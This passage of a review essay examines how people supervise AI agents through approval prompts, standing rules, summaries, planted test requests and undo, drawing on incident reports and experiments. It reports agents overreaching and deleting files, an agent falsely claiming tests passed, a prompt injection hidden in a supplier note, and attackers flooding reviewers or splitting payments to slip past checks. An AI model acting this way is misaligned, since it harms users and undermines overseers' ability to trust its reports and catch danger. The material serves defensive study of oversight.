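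The interviews and survey relied on volunteers, who may care more about permissions than most developers do. People outside software development don't seem to check much more carefully. In another 2026 study, which Salerno and colleagues summarize, participants explicitly approved most of a simulated agent's overreach.

### Approvals in 290 accident and security reports

Public accident reports show what can happen when approval fails. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of coding agents mishandling files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a website where developers share code and report faults. The agent had done harm in 158 reports, another 49 demonstrated an attack, and the remaining 83 described a weakness without showing that it caused damage.

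Zhong and colleagues assigned each report one or more causes. The surrounding software was a cause in 218 reports, for example because its filter blocked one deletion command but not another with the same effect. The model was a cause in 168, and the user's review in 105.

The 105 reports involving user review fall into two overlapping groups. In 80, the user had let actions run without a prompt. In 31, a prompt appeared but didn't show what the command would do. These add up to 111, so at least six reports involved both problems.

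In the larger group, the user had already turned the prompts off, so there was no prompt to misread. Zhong and colleagues say that users accept this risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Strict protection can also lead users to turn it off. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

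Some errors would be hard to catch even with a confirmation prompt. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell reads an unquoted "~" as that directory. A developer who knew about the stray file could easily have approved the command after reading it.

These counts can't show how often careless approval causes accidents, because nobody knows how many sessions went well, and people who report an accident publicly may leave out that they approved the command. Neither group includes someone who approved a clear prompt without reading it, as many of Anthropic's testers seem to have done. But the 80 reports do show a problem that approval rates don't capture. Frequent prompts lead some people to stop answering them altogether, and the agent then runs unchecked.

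## Do clearer questions or standing rules help people supervise an AI assistant?

Clearer questions seem to help people refuse harmful requests, especially when the prompt includes what the assistant did earlier. Standing rules can reduce the number of prompts, but in an experiment with 113 people, those who set such rules allowed more overreach. Most of their rules required the assistant to keep asking, and they then approved two thirds of the overreach it asked about.

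### Deciding in advance

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with budgeting. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient.

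Each participant used one of three arrangements:

- **Per-action approval:** the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automatic review:** a model let eight actions run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- **Standing rules:** before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran without a prompt.

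| | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules stopped 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also stopped 14.5 points less than people with automatic review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Standing rules didn't reliably save time either, because setting them took about half a minute.

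Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

For the private-information category, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", which only postpones the decision, and ten chose "never". Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything the tasks required. But participants didn't know what the assistant would propose, and someone who might later want help finding an old message has a good reason not to choose "never".

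A real product would also need software to categorize the agent's tools correctly. Yan categorized them by hand for the experiment and separately tested how well a language model could do it. In a simulation, "never" rules based on the model's labels missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

### Why didn't fewer prompts bring closer reading?

People with standing rules saw prompts only for the overreach actions they had assigned to "ask", while everyone in the other two groups saw prompts for all seven. Someone firmly against an action could have chosen "never", and their likely refusal would then be missing from the 66.8% approval rate. The rate therefore doesn't show that setting rules made people less careful.

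But this selection probably explains only part of the gap. Across all the overreach actions in the standing-rules group, prompted or not, 60% went ahead, which is still 20 points above the rate for per-action approval. The result also doesn't depend on the extra participants Yan later recruited only for the standing-rules group. Among the 94 people from the original random assignment, the gap was 25 points, although only 16 of them had standing rules.

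The experiment can't show what caused the remaining gap, because the three arrangements differed in several ways. Cutting prompts didn't help, possibly because 18 prompts in a few minutes were too few to reduce people's attention in the first place. Also, five of the roughly seven prompts removed were for harmless tasks such as searching the inbox, and people with standing rules still saw an average of 5.7 of the seven possible overreach prompts.

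They also didn't spend much longer on each prompt. Dividing decision time by the number of prompts gives about 9 seconds with standing rules, 8 with per-action approval and 12 with automatic review. People with automatic review still approved slightly more overreach than people who judged every action, so the extra time apparently didn't make them stricter.

Many participants may have understood the request and approved it anyway. "Read your private messages" is hard to misread, but people with standing rules approved it 17 times out of 23. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. In 56 cases, someone in the standing-rules group had answered "never" about an overreach action and later saw a prompt for it, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

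Some approvals were probably reasonable changes of mind. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned tasks didn't call for it, but a traveler may still want $12 insurance. At least 84% of people in each group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Without that call, the approval rates fall to 32% for per-action approval, 40% for automatic review and 61% for standing rules, so the call doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

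### Why did these people catch more than the coding testers?

People asked to approve each action stopped 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. In the first group, 94% of the required actions still went ahead, so people weren't refusing everything.

Yan's participants had much easier conditions than the testers. Seven of the 18 actions they saw were bad, whereas each tester saw one dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. People miss more targets when targets are rare. The participants only had to supervise, and Yan had told them to act as if they were overseeing a new assistant, while the testers were doing coding work. The participants also read ordinary sentences such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", while the testers had to recognize danger in a command.

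The short session probably explains less of the difference, because the testers stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early. The experiments can't separate the effects of rarity, attention and wording, but Yan's 60% is probably too optimistic for someone who gets one bad request a month while doing something else. However, the simulation put nobody's money or messages at risk, and real losses might make people more careful.

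### Narrower permissions at the moment of asking

People seem more willing to make a lasting decision when they can see a concrete request and choose a narrow permission. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Options, Not Clicks* with ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. An ordinary "Always Allow" button might let the agent search any folder from then on. ConLeash offers choices such as allowing searches only within the current project, and prompts the user again if the agent goes outside that limit.

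Sixteen people used both ConLeash's prompts and the ordinary buttons. Beforehand, 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. They granted lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. ConLeash's narrower permissions then let 41.9% of the agent's tool calls run without another prompt.

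By contrast, only 19% of the rules in Yan's experiment settled anything in advance. Those participants had to decide about a whole category, such as spending money, before seeing any requests. The two groups were also very different, since most of the people who tried ConLeash used agents every day. Li and colleagues don't report how many harmful requests people refused. When an agent oversteps a narrow limit, the user gets another prompt and may approve it as readily as Yan's participants did.

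A firm prohibition avoids that problem. Li and colleagues also asked each participant to write three prohibitions in plain language, such as never sending a certain tax form to anyone else. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions. The failures came from vague instructions such as "don't touch my photos". People can therefore write rules that settle whether an assistant may do something, at least when they know the task and someone asks them to.

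### Showing what an action would complete

A permission request can also cover too little of a task to reveal the danger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The request appears harmless because the recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary.

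*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* proposes the Cumulative Consent Ledger, a prompt organized around the consequence of approving an action. It quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. A sentence above the buttons gives the consequence, which in the paper's example is that an attachment containing raw invoice rows would go to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events that sentence is based on. The prompt leaves the user to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

 

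The researchers compared this prompt with two simpler prompts and with a full log that gave the same facts in chronological order. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each design, made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were malicious.

| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
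| Details, original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence-oriented prompt | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Adding the details, the restriction and the log cut harmful approvals by 22.5 percentage points, and the new prompt, which organized the same facts around the consequence, cut them by another 8.3. The second reduction is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate was 7.9 points with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The new prompt also didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, as people approved seven of 30 such requests with the log and the same number with the new prompt.

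The better prompts took longer to answer. At the median times, answering 100 consequence-oriented prompts would take about 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for short descriptions. The extra time may be worthwhile for a few important actions, but hardly for every command. The study didn't test whether people would keep reading the consequence statement after seeing hundreds of harmless ones.

The volunteers saw correct statements, but a real product would have to work out the consequences itself. In a separate test, the monitoring software behind the prompt detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. The researchers have not yet tested how people respond when a confident statement is wrong.

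### Can people rely on a summary?

A summary can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three small studies of an agent that operates websites by clicking and typing. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price it couldn't find, and only three of those participants noticed.

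The team then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. People judged 77% of the agent's answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who correctly rejected an answer took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, though this difference was also uncertain. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements contributed to this.

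An agent's own account is a weak basis for such a display. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,115 coding sessions. On average, the reports mentioned only 9.4% of the actions. Any useful summary leaves out most steps, but some reports also contained claims that the logs didn't support. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had never run them. When agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to lean toward the plan and away from what they had done.

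### Grouping checks

Grouping several steps into one check can save time if the group isn't too large. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. They checked its work either once at the end or at a few points that the team's model had selected to save time. With the intermediate checks, the average task took 229 seconds instead of 265, and each check took 38% less time because people had fewer steps to review. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks.

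Intermediate checks cut task time by about 29% when the agent made its error early, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Six of the seven tasks each person supervised contained an error, so people had good reason to look. The model also covers only time, so it is a poor guide to when an agent should ask before deleting a file.

Reviewing a plan is another way to group decisions. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people oversee agents on live websites in four ways. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based approaches, but people didn't become correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. Users still have to recognize mistakes that happen while the agent carries out the plan.

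*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined how people and agents deal with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as a preselected box that shares their data. Human oversight helped avoid more of these designs, but people overseeing an agent tended to focus on the path it was taking, which added to their mental load and left them less aware of the manipulation on the page.

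## How often can an agent ask before its checks stop working?

Nobody has found a number of prompts that is safe for every user and agent, and the results so far suggest that none exists. The statistical model from the three-week app-permission experiment predicts that a typical student would still refuse about 68% of risky apps after 50 static warnings. Anthropic's paid testers blocked only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. The students had a list of what to refuse and often met a risky app, whereas the testers had no list and saw only one dangerous command each.

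How much human review is needed also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's. The same paper cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. That figure describes company practice, but it doesn't show whether the people who step in notice mistakes. Industrial alarm limits don't show this either, because they mostly reflect how fast operators can respond.

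A developer can still make a rough estimate from the decline that researchers measured in the permission experiment or from one of two mathematical models of checking. These three methods estimate different things, so the developer also needs to measure how carefully people check the agent's real requests.

### How long did people keep refusing risky apps?

Vance and colleagues fitted a model to the permission experiment that predicts the log-odds of refusing a risky app. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 0 corresponds to a 50% chance and 1.386 to an 80% chance. If *n* is the number of warnings a student has already seen, the log-odds are:

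- 2.082 − 0.027*n* for the static warning
- 2.320 − 0.012*n* for the polymorphic warning

A typical student falls to 80% with the static warning when the first expression equals 1.386, which happens at *n* = (2.082 − 1.386) / 0.027, or about 26 warnings. The table gives the results for other levels.

| Share of risky apps refused | Static warnings seen | Polymorphic warnings seen |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 13 | 49 |
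| 80% | 26 | 78 |
| 70% | 46 | 123 |
| 50% | 77 | 193 |

The students saw about 71 warnings each on average, so the figures of 123 and 193 are extrapolations well beyond the data. The refusal rate for the static warning also starts at 89% in the model, so even the first warning would fall short of a 90% target for refusing risky apps.

At the experiment's pace of 4.7 warnings a weekday, a student would take five or six days to see 26. A coding agent that asks 100 times in an eight-hour day would reach 26 in about two hours. But the experiment can't show whether 26 prompts in one morning have the same effect as 26 spread over a week. The calculation also leaves out recovery during breaks. In the model, a break of a day or more helps as much as having seen 29 fewer static warnings, though that estimate is very uncertain.

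The figure of 78 polymorphic warnings is probably too high. It depends partly on a small head start for the polymorphic group that could easily be due to chance, without which it drops to 58. The model also predicts that a typical student would still refuse 81% of risky apps after 71 polymorphic warnings, but the group refused 76% by the end. For the static warning, the prediction of 54% is close to the observed 55%.

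Differences between people matter even more. The published share of variation due to individual students implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 in their log-odds of refusing. If those differences follow a bell curve, about one student in six would refuse 72% of the time or less from the start and fall to 50% after about 35 static warnings. Another one in six would stay above 80% for at least 68 warnings. A limit based on the typical student would therefore come too late for some people and far too early for others.

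### A reviewer whose attention runs out

The permission experiment measured the effect of showing people more warnings, but it didn't test whether a system should ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores that question with a simulation. An automatic guard scores each action's risk, lets the low-scoring ones run and refers the others to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action it is sent until the number of requests exceeds its capacity. Each further request then makes it less reliable, down to a minimum.

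If *C* is the capacity and *n* is the number of requests so far, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per request, reaches 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, then stays there.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, with dangerous ones spread evenly among them. If it asks about all 100, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25, an average of 59% of those in the next 40 and 20% of those in the last 35, or about 56% overall. If it instead asks about only 25 actions, which include 80% of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches all of those with a quarter of the prompts, but the other 20% run without review.

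The improvement comes entirely from choosing the right actions. Asking about 25 actions is better than asking about everything only if those 25 contain more than 56% of the dangers, and 25 picked at random would contain only about 25%. It can also be worthwhile to ask about somewhat more actions than the reviewer has capacity for. If the 50 riskiest actions contained 95% of the dangers, spread evenly among the 50, the reviewer would catch 87% of those, or about 83% of all the dangers.

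In this model, a harmless prompt does damage only by using up attention before a dangerous one arrives. Turan simulates an attacker who exploits this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard refers 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it refers only 26%, the attack never succeeds until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions, after which its chances also rise.

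Turan also ran the simulation on 125 actions labeled by hand. With a capacity of 25, asking about every action let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while the best policy asked about 64% of actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. With a capacity of 50, asking about every action let through 39% of the dangerous ones, while the best policy asked about 72% of actions and let through 22%. But Turan deliberately chose difficult cases, and two thirds of the actions were dangerous. In an ordinary coding session, where nearly every action is harmless, asking about 64% of them would be far too much.

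The main weakness is that Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it. No experiment has shown that a reviewer of agent actions has a capacity of 25 or gets two points worse with each request. The formula also omits recovery after a break and mistakes by a fresh reviewer, yet Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If the curve were scaled down to start at 17%, a reviewer asked about all 100 actions would catch about 9% of the dangerous ones, and a reviewer asked about only the chosen 25 would catch about 14%. Asking less would still be better, but neither policy would offer much protection.

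*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) shows how much such assumptions matter. It simulates sessions of ten tasks in which each prompt makes the next approval more likely. Changing the strength of this effect changed the ranking of the prompting policies. The researchers conclude that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are "the ones that matter". In the same tests, an attacker could get around a rule about large payments by splitting one into small payments, which the system never asked about. A limit on the total amount stopped this. A system that asks less therefore needs rules that cover the combined effect of actions as well as each action alone.

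*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic checks the work of its internal agents. Automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, AI filters these further, and people review about 50. Even if reviewers give those 50 their full attention, whether they catch a problem depends almost entirely on how the software chose the transcripts.

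### Checking to save time

Zhou and colleagues ask where checks should go so that the user gets a correct result in the least time. They began by watching eight people supervise agents that shopped, booked travel, edited images, processed documents and played a cooking game. When something went wrong, people usually followed the same cycle:

1. **Confirm:** they looked at the result to see whether it was right.
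2. **Diagnose:** they went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
3. **Correct:** they told the agent what to do differently.
4. **Redo:** they waited while the agent repeated the work from that step onward.

Frequent checks add time for confirming but leave fewer steps to diagnose and redo. To find the best balance, the model calculates the expected time for every possible next check. Let *V*(*i*) be the shortest expected time to finish when the user knows that everything up to step *i* is correct. If the next check comes after step *j*, and each type of work takes the same time at every step, the expected time is:

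*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *q*(*m*) × [*d* × (*m* − *i*) + *k* + *r* × (*j* − *m* + 1) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

Here *c* is the time for one confirmation, *d* is the time to inspect one step, *k* is the time to explain a correction, and *r* is the time to redo one step. The sum runs over every step since the last check. *P* is the chance that all those steps are correct, and *q*(*m*) is the chance that the first mistake is at step *m*.

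The part before the sum covers the confirmation and, if everything is correct, the remaining work from step *j*. The sum covers the cases in which something is wrong. In those cases, the user inspects each step up to the mistake and corrects it, the agent redoes that step and the later ones, and the user continues from the last correct step. *V*(*i*) is the smallest *T*(*i*, *j*) over all possible next checks. Nothing remains after the last step passes its check, so a computer can solve the problem by starting there and working backward.

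Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, which the agent gets right 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The best plan is to check after step 2 and, if both steps are right, again after step 5. If the first check shows that step 1 was right but step 2 was wrong, the next check comes after step 3.

With one minute as the unit, the formula gives an expected 7.5 minutes of checking and repair for this plan, compared with 9.7 minutes for a single check at the end and 9.0 for a check after every step. These totals exclude the time to explain corrections, which doesn't affect where the checks should go. The early check is worthwhile because the first two steps are the least reliable and a mistake there spoils everything that follows.

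In the team's 48-person test, the model's schedule cut the average task time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it to a single check at the end. Time fell by 17% for shopping and 16% for the cooking game, but only 7% for image editing. People spent more time confirming, but diagnosis time fell by 17% and redo time by 22%. Confirming and diagnosing took only about a fifth of the average task time and the agent's own work took the rest, so avoiding repeated work saved more time than making each check faster would have.

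A more reliable agent needs fewer checks. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, but only one, at the end, when it got 99% right. The agents in the 48-person test had success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step, so they would finish only about a third of the tasks without a mistake. The same time savings can't be expected with an agent that rarely makes mistakes.

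The model also assumes that people check carefully and always find the mistake. In the earlier study with eight people, participants missed a mistake in five of 40 attempts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites another experiment, in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran only generic checks. If users approve wrong results, adding checks won't save the time the model predicts. It may even make them trust later steps more, because they believe they have verified the earlier ones.

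Finally, the model counts only time, so it treats even an email sent to the wrong person as repairable.

### Protecting against harm or saving time?

The methods can give very different results. Suppose a travel-booking agent takes 16 steps, the last of which is a nonrefundable payment, and gets each step right 99% of the time. With the timings for image editing, the model by Zhou and colleagues would place its only check after the last step, when the money has already been spent. Turan's method, which is designed to minimize the share of dangerous actions that get through, would have the agent ask before paying if the guard gave the payment a high risk score, however long the user took to answer.

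The permission experiment helps predict whether a prompt will still work, but it doesn't show which actions need one. A user who has already dismissed 77 similar messages about hotel searches may give little attention to even a well-timed payment prompt.

The methods also lead to different choices about which prompts to remove. To save time, a designer would drop checks on steps the agent nearly always gets right, including the payment. To prevent harm, the designer would keep the payment prompt and drop checks on unreliable but harmless steps, such as choosing which hotels to list first. Zhou and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest extending the model to include financial loss and other harm, and adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions however reliable the agent is.

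### Planting test requests

A company can measure its own limit by planting harmless requests that users ought to reject, as Anthropic did with its testers. Pistillo and colleagues describe similar tests already in use elsewhere. The US Transportation Security Administration adds fake images of weapons to the X-rays that screeners check, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows.

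Pistillo and colleagues found no published test that plants flaws to measure how well people inside the leading AI companies review AI agents' work. They recommend measuring how many planted flaws get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. A team that uses an automatic reviewer should therefore send some planted requests through that reviewer first. Planting them only among the requests that people receive would show how well people judge those requests, but not how many dangerous ones never reach them.

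The planted requests need to be clearly wrong. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The cautious reviewer considered 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one 87. A developer who approves one of the disputed actions may therefore have judged it differently rather than failed to check it. A request to upload the project's passwords to an unknown website is less open to dispute. The test should also include unusual but harmless requests, to detect people who refuse everything.

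Where the planted requests appear in a session also matters. Unlike Anthropic, a company can test the same people over several weeks. It can plant requests at random points in their sessions and compare each person's early results with their later ones.

To measure a catch rate of around 80% to within ten percentage points, a team needs about 60 planted requests. If one prompt in 100 is planted and each developer sees 100 prompts a day, that takes one developer about three months but a team of 20 only three days. To tell whether people do worse late in a session, the team needs to plant requests both early and late. It would need about 100 of each to reliably detect a drop as large as the one among Anthropic's testers, from 17% to 5%. A company can therefore use this method to find a limit for a group, but an individual developer can't easily use it to find a personal one.

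Planting test requests can also change how carefully people check. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, airports show screeners images of fictitious weapons partly because people miss rare targets more often, and the extra images make targets less rare. The system also tells screeners how they did, which they would seldom learn from real threats. These effects are useful while the tests continue, but if a company stops after a month, people may become less careful than its figures suggest. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that such tests probably overstate how much people catch, because people act differently when they suspect a test.

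*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) suggests another comparison, which helps explain why reviewers miss problems. The company measures how many problems reviewers catch in past cases when they have plenty of time and information, then how many of the same kind they catch under their normal workload. If they catch 90% in the first test and 40% in the second, the workload or the repetition is probably the cause. If they catch 40% in both, the requests are too hard to understand, and sending fewer won't help much.

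### Timing and counting the answers

The time people spend on each prompt is easier to record but harder to interpret. Someone who approves a 40-line script in two seconds hasn't read it, but someone who takes two minutes may have studied it or been doing something else.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, written by AI agents. The median time between an agent submitting a change and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the average number of comments on the code fell by 22%. Yu and colleagues think that the changes waited longer in a queue while people spent less time examining them. Because a longer delay can be mistaken for more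 careful review, a company should record how long a request is open on the screen and in use, not how long it has been waiting.

The same study shows why a rising approval rate is ambiguous. People approved 28% of the agents' changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also draw fewer comments, and companies updated their agents during the study. Without a separate measure of code quality, the approvals and comments can't show whether people had become careless or the agents had improved.

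*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing how often people overrule a system with how often it is wrong. If an audit finds that 3% of an agent's requests deserved refusal and a user has never refused one, that user isn't reviewing them effectively. But even if the two rates match, the user may be refusing the wrong requests.

A company could also check whether the rejection rate changes during a session by taking all sessions with at least 50 prompts and comparing the first ten prompts with the last ten. Using only long sessions keeps the same people in both groups. The company should also compare similar actions, such as file deletions with file deletions, because an agent may explore at the start of a session and make most of its changes later. If people reject fewer requests as the session goes on but still catch the planted ones, the agent has probably learned what they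 want. If they also miss more of the planted ones, they have probably stopped checking.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest also tracking whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise. They recommend that a company respond to missed tests with a break, a change of duties or more training. But they warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and managers might use the results to judge employees' performance. People may also learn to spot the tests instead of the dangers, or wait thirty seconds before each click because they know the company is timing them. Reporting results only for groups would reduce the surveillance problem, and regularly writing new test requests would make them harder to recognize.

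### Turning the results into a limit

Once a company has these figures, it can set a limit for its own users and agent. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load for each reviewer over a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk, but they don't propose a number. When requests exceed the limit, they say, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. A company could decide, for example, that people must catch at least 80% of planted dangers, then set the limit just below the number of requests at which the catch rate drops under 80%.

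The limit should count every prompt a person sees, including those from other agents. Someone who supervises five agents with a limit of 20 prompts each could still face 100. To slow the agents down, the software has to delay the actions that need approval. If it lets those actions run without approval because the reviewer is busy, an attacker has a reason to keep the reviewer busy.

This kind of limit works only if people catch enough planted dangers at the start of a session. If they catch 80% of the first ten and 50% of the next forty, the company can cut the number of prompts or spread them among more people. But if they catch only 17% from the beginning, as Anthropic's testers did, even one prompt a day may be too unreliable to prevent serious harm.

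## When should software act, offer undo, ask, or refuse?

Software should ask when the question is likely to prevent more harm than the interruption causes. If people approve nearly everything, asking prevents very little harm, so the software needs a different safeguard, such as an undo, a delay, an automatic reviewer or a limit on what the action can reach. The right choice depends largely on whether anyone can reverse the action and whether only the user knows if they want it.

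### What is a question worth?

Suppose an action has a chance *p* of being wrong and would then cause a loss *L*. If the software acts without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the user catches a wrong action with probability *c*, which reduces the expected loss to (1 − *c*)*pL*, but the interruption has its own cost, *k*. Asking is better than acting when:

*c* × *p* × *L* > *k*

For example, an agent is about to delete a folder that looks unused. There is a 2% chance that the folder matters, and rebuilding it would take ten hours. Answering a prompt and getting back to work takes half a minute. Neither a careful user nor a habituated one refuses harmless deletions, but the careful user catches 80% of bad ones, while the habituated user catches 5%, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 or more prompts.

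The agent could also leave the folder alone, which would waste five minutes later if the folder was unused. Or it could move the folder to the trash. The table is based on the assumptions that the user would notice 90% of mistakes before the trash was emptied and would need five minutes to restore the folder.

| Option | Expected minutes lost, careful user | Expected minutes lost, habituated user |
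|---|---|---|
| Delete without asking | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Ask, then delete if approved | 2.9 | 11.9 |
| Leave the folder alone | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Move it to the trash | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Asking saves the careful user 9.6 minutes of expected loss for half a minute of effort. It saves the habituated user only 0.6 minutes, so it is barely worthwhile. But deleting without asking still loses 12 minutes on average, and for this user the agent would do better to leave the folder alone. Moving the folder to the trash is best for both users because it doesn't rely on anyone reading a prompt.

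The formula leaves out how a prompt affects people's responses to later ones. In the three-week app-permission experiment, each static warning cut the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7%. For someone who catches around 80% of dangers, that lowers the catch rate by about half a percentage point. If the next 20 prompts concern equally risky deletions, one extra prompt now adds about 1.2 minutes of expected loss later, more than twice the time lost to the interruption itself.

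The chance of error is also hard to estimate. An agent about to delete the wrong folder has usually identified it as the right one, so its estimate of *p* will be too low exactly when a check would be most useful.

### Acting on a guess

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a similar rule for software that guesses what people want. Horvitz applied it in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook that read each email the user opened and estimated the chance that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

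In this approach, each option has one value if the user wants the service and another if they don't. The software multiplies each value by the probability of that case, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total. The following values are invented for illustration.

| Option | Value if the user wants it | Value if the user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
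| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With these values, the software should do nothing if the chance that the user wants the service is below 29%, ask if it is between 29% and 80%, and act if it is above 80%.

If the user says yes to every question, asking has the same result as acting but adds an interruption, so it is never the best option. The software should then act when the chance is above 59% and do nothing when it is below. At 40%, for instance, it should do nothing instead of asking.

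Horvitz also recommends "doing less" when the right action is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't work out the date of a meeting, it displayed the most likely week and left the user to choose. An agent that receives a vague request to clean up old files could list the candidates instead of deleting the files it guesses the user meant. LookOut's errors did little harm, however, since an unwanted calendar window takes a second to close.

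### Why do designers prefer undo?

In *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* (2005), Platt argues that programs ask for confirmation so often that nobody pays attention. Salon (2000) had earlier reported a similar observation by the interface designer Jef Raskin, that habituation helps experienced people work faster but also makes them click "OK" when they should click "Cancel".

Raskin's son Aza took the argument further in "Never Use a Warning When You Mean Undo" (*A List Apart*, 2007), arguing that making a warning harder to dismiss doesn't solve the problem. The game Guild Wars, for example, required players to type a character's name before deleting it, which may make them think about the typing instead of the deletion. Gmail deletes a message immediately, offers an undo link, and keeps the message in the trash in case the user changes their mind later.

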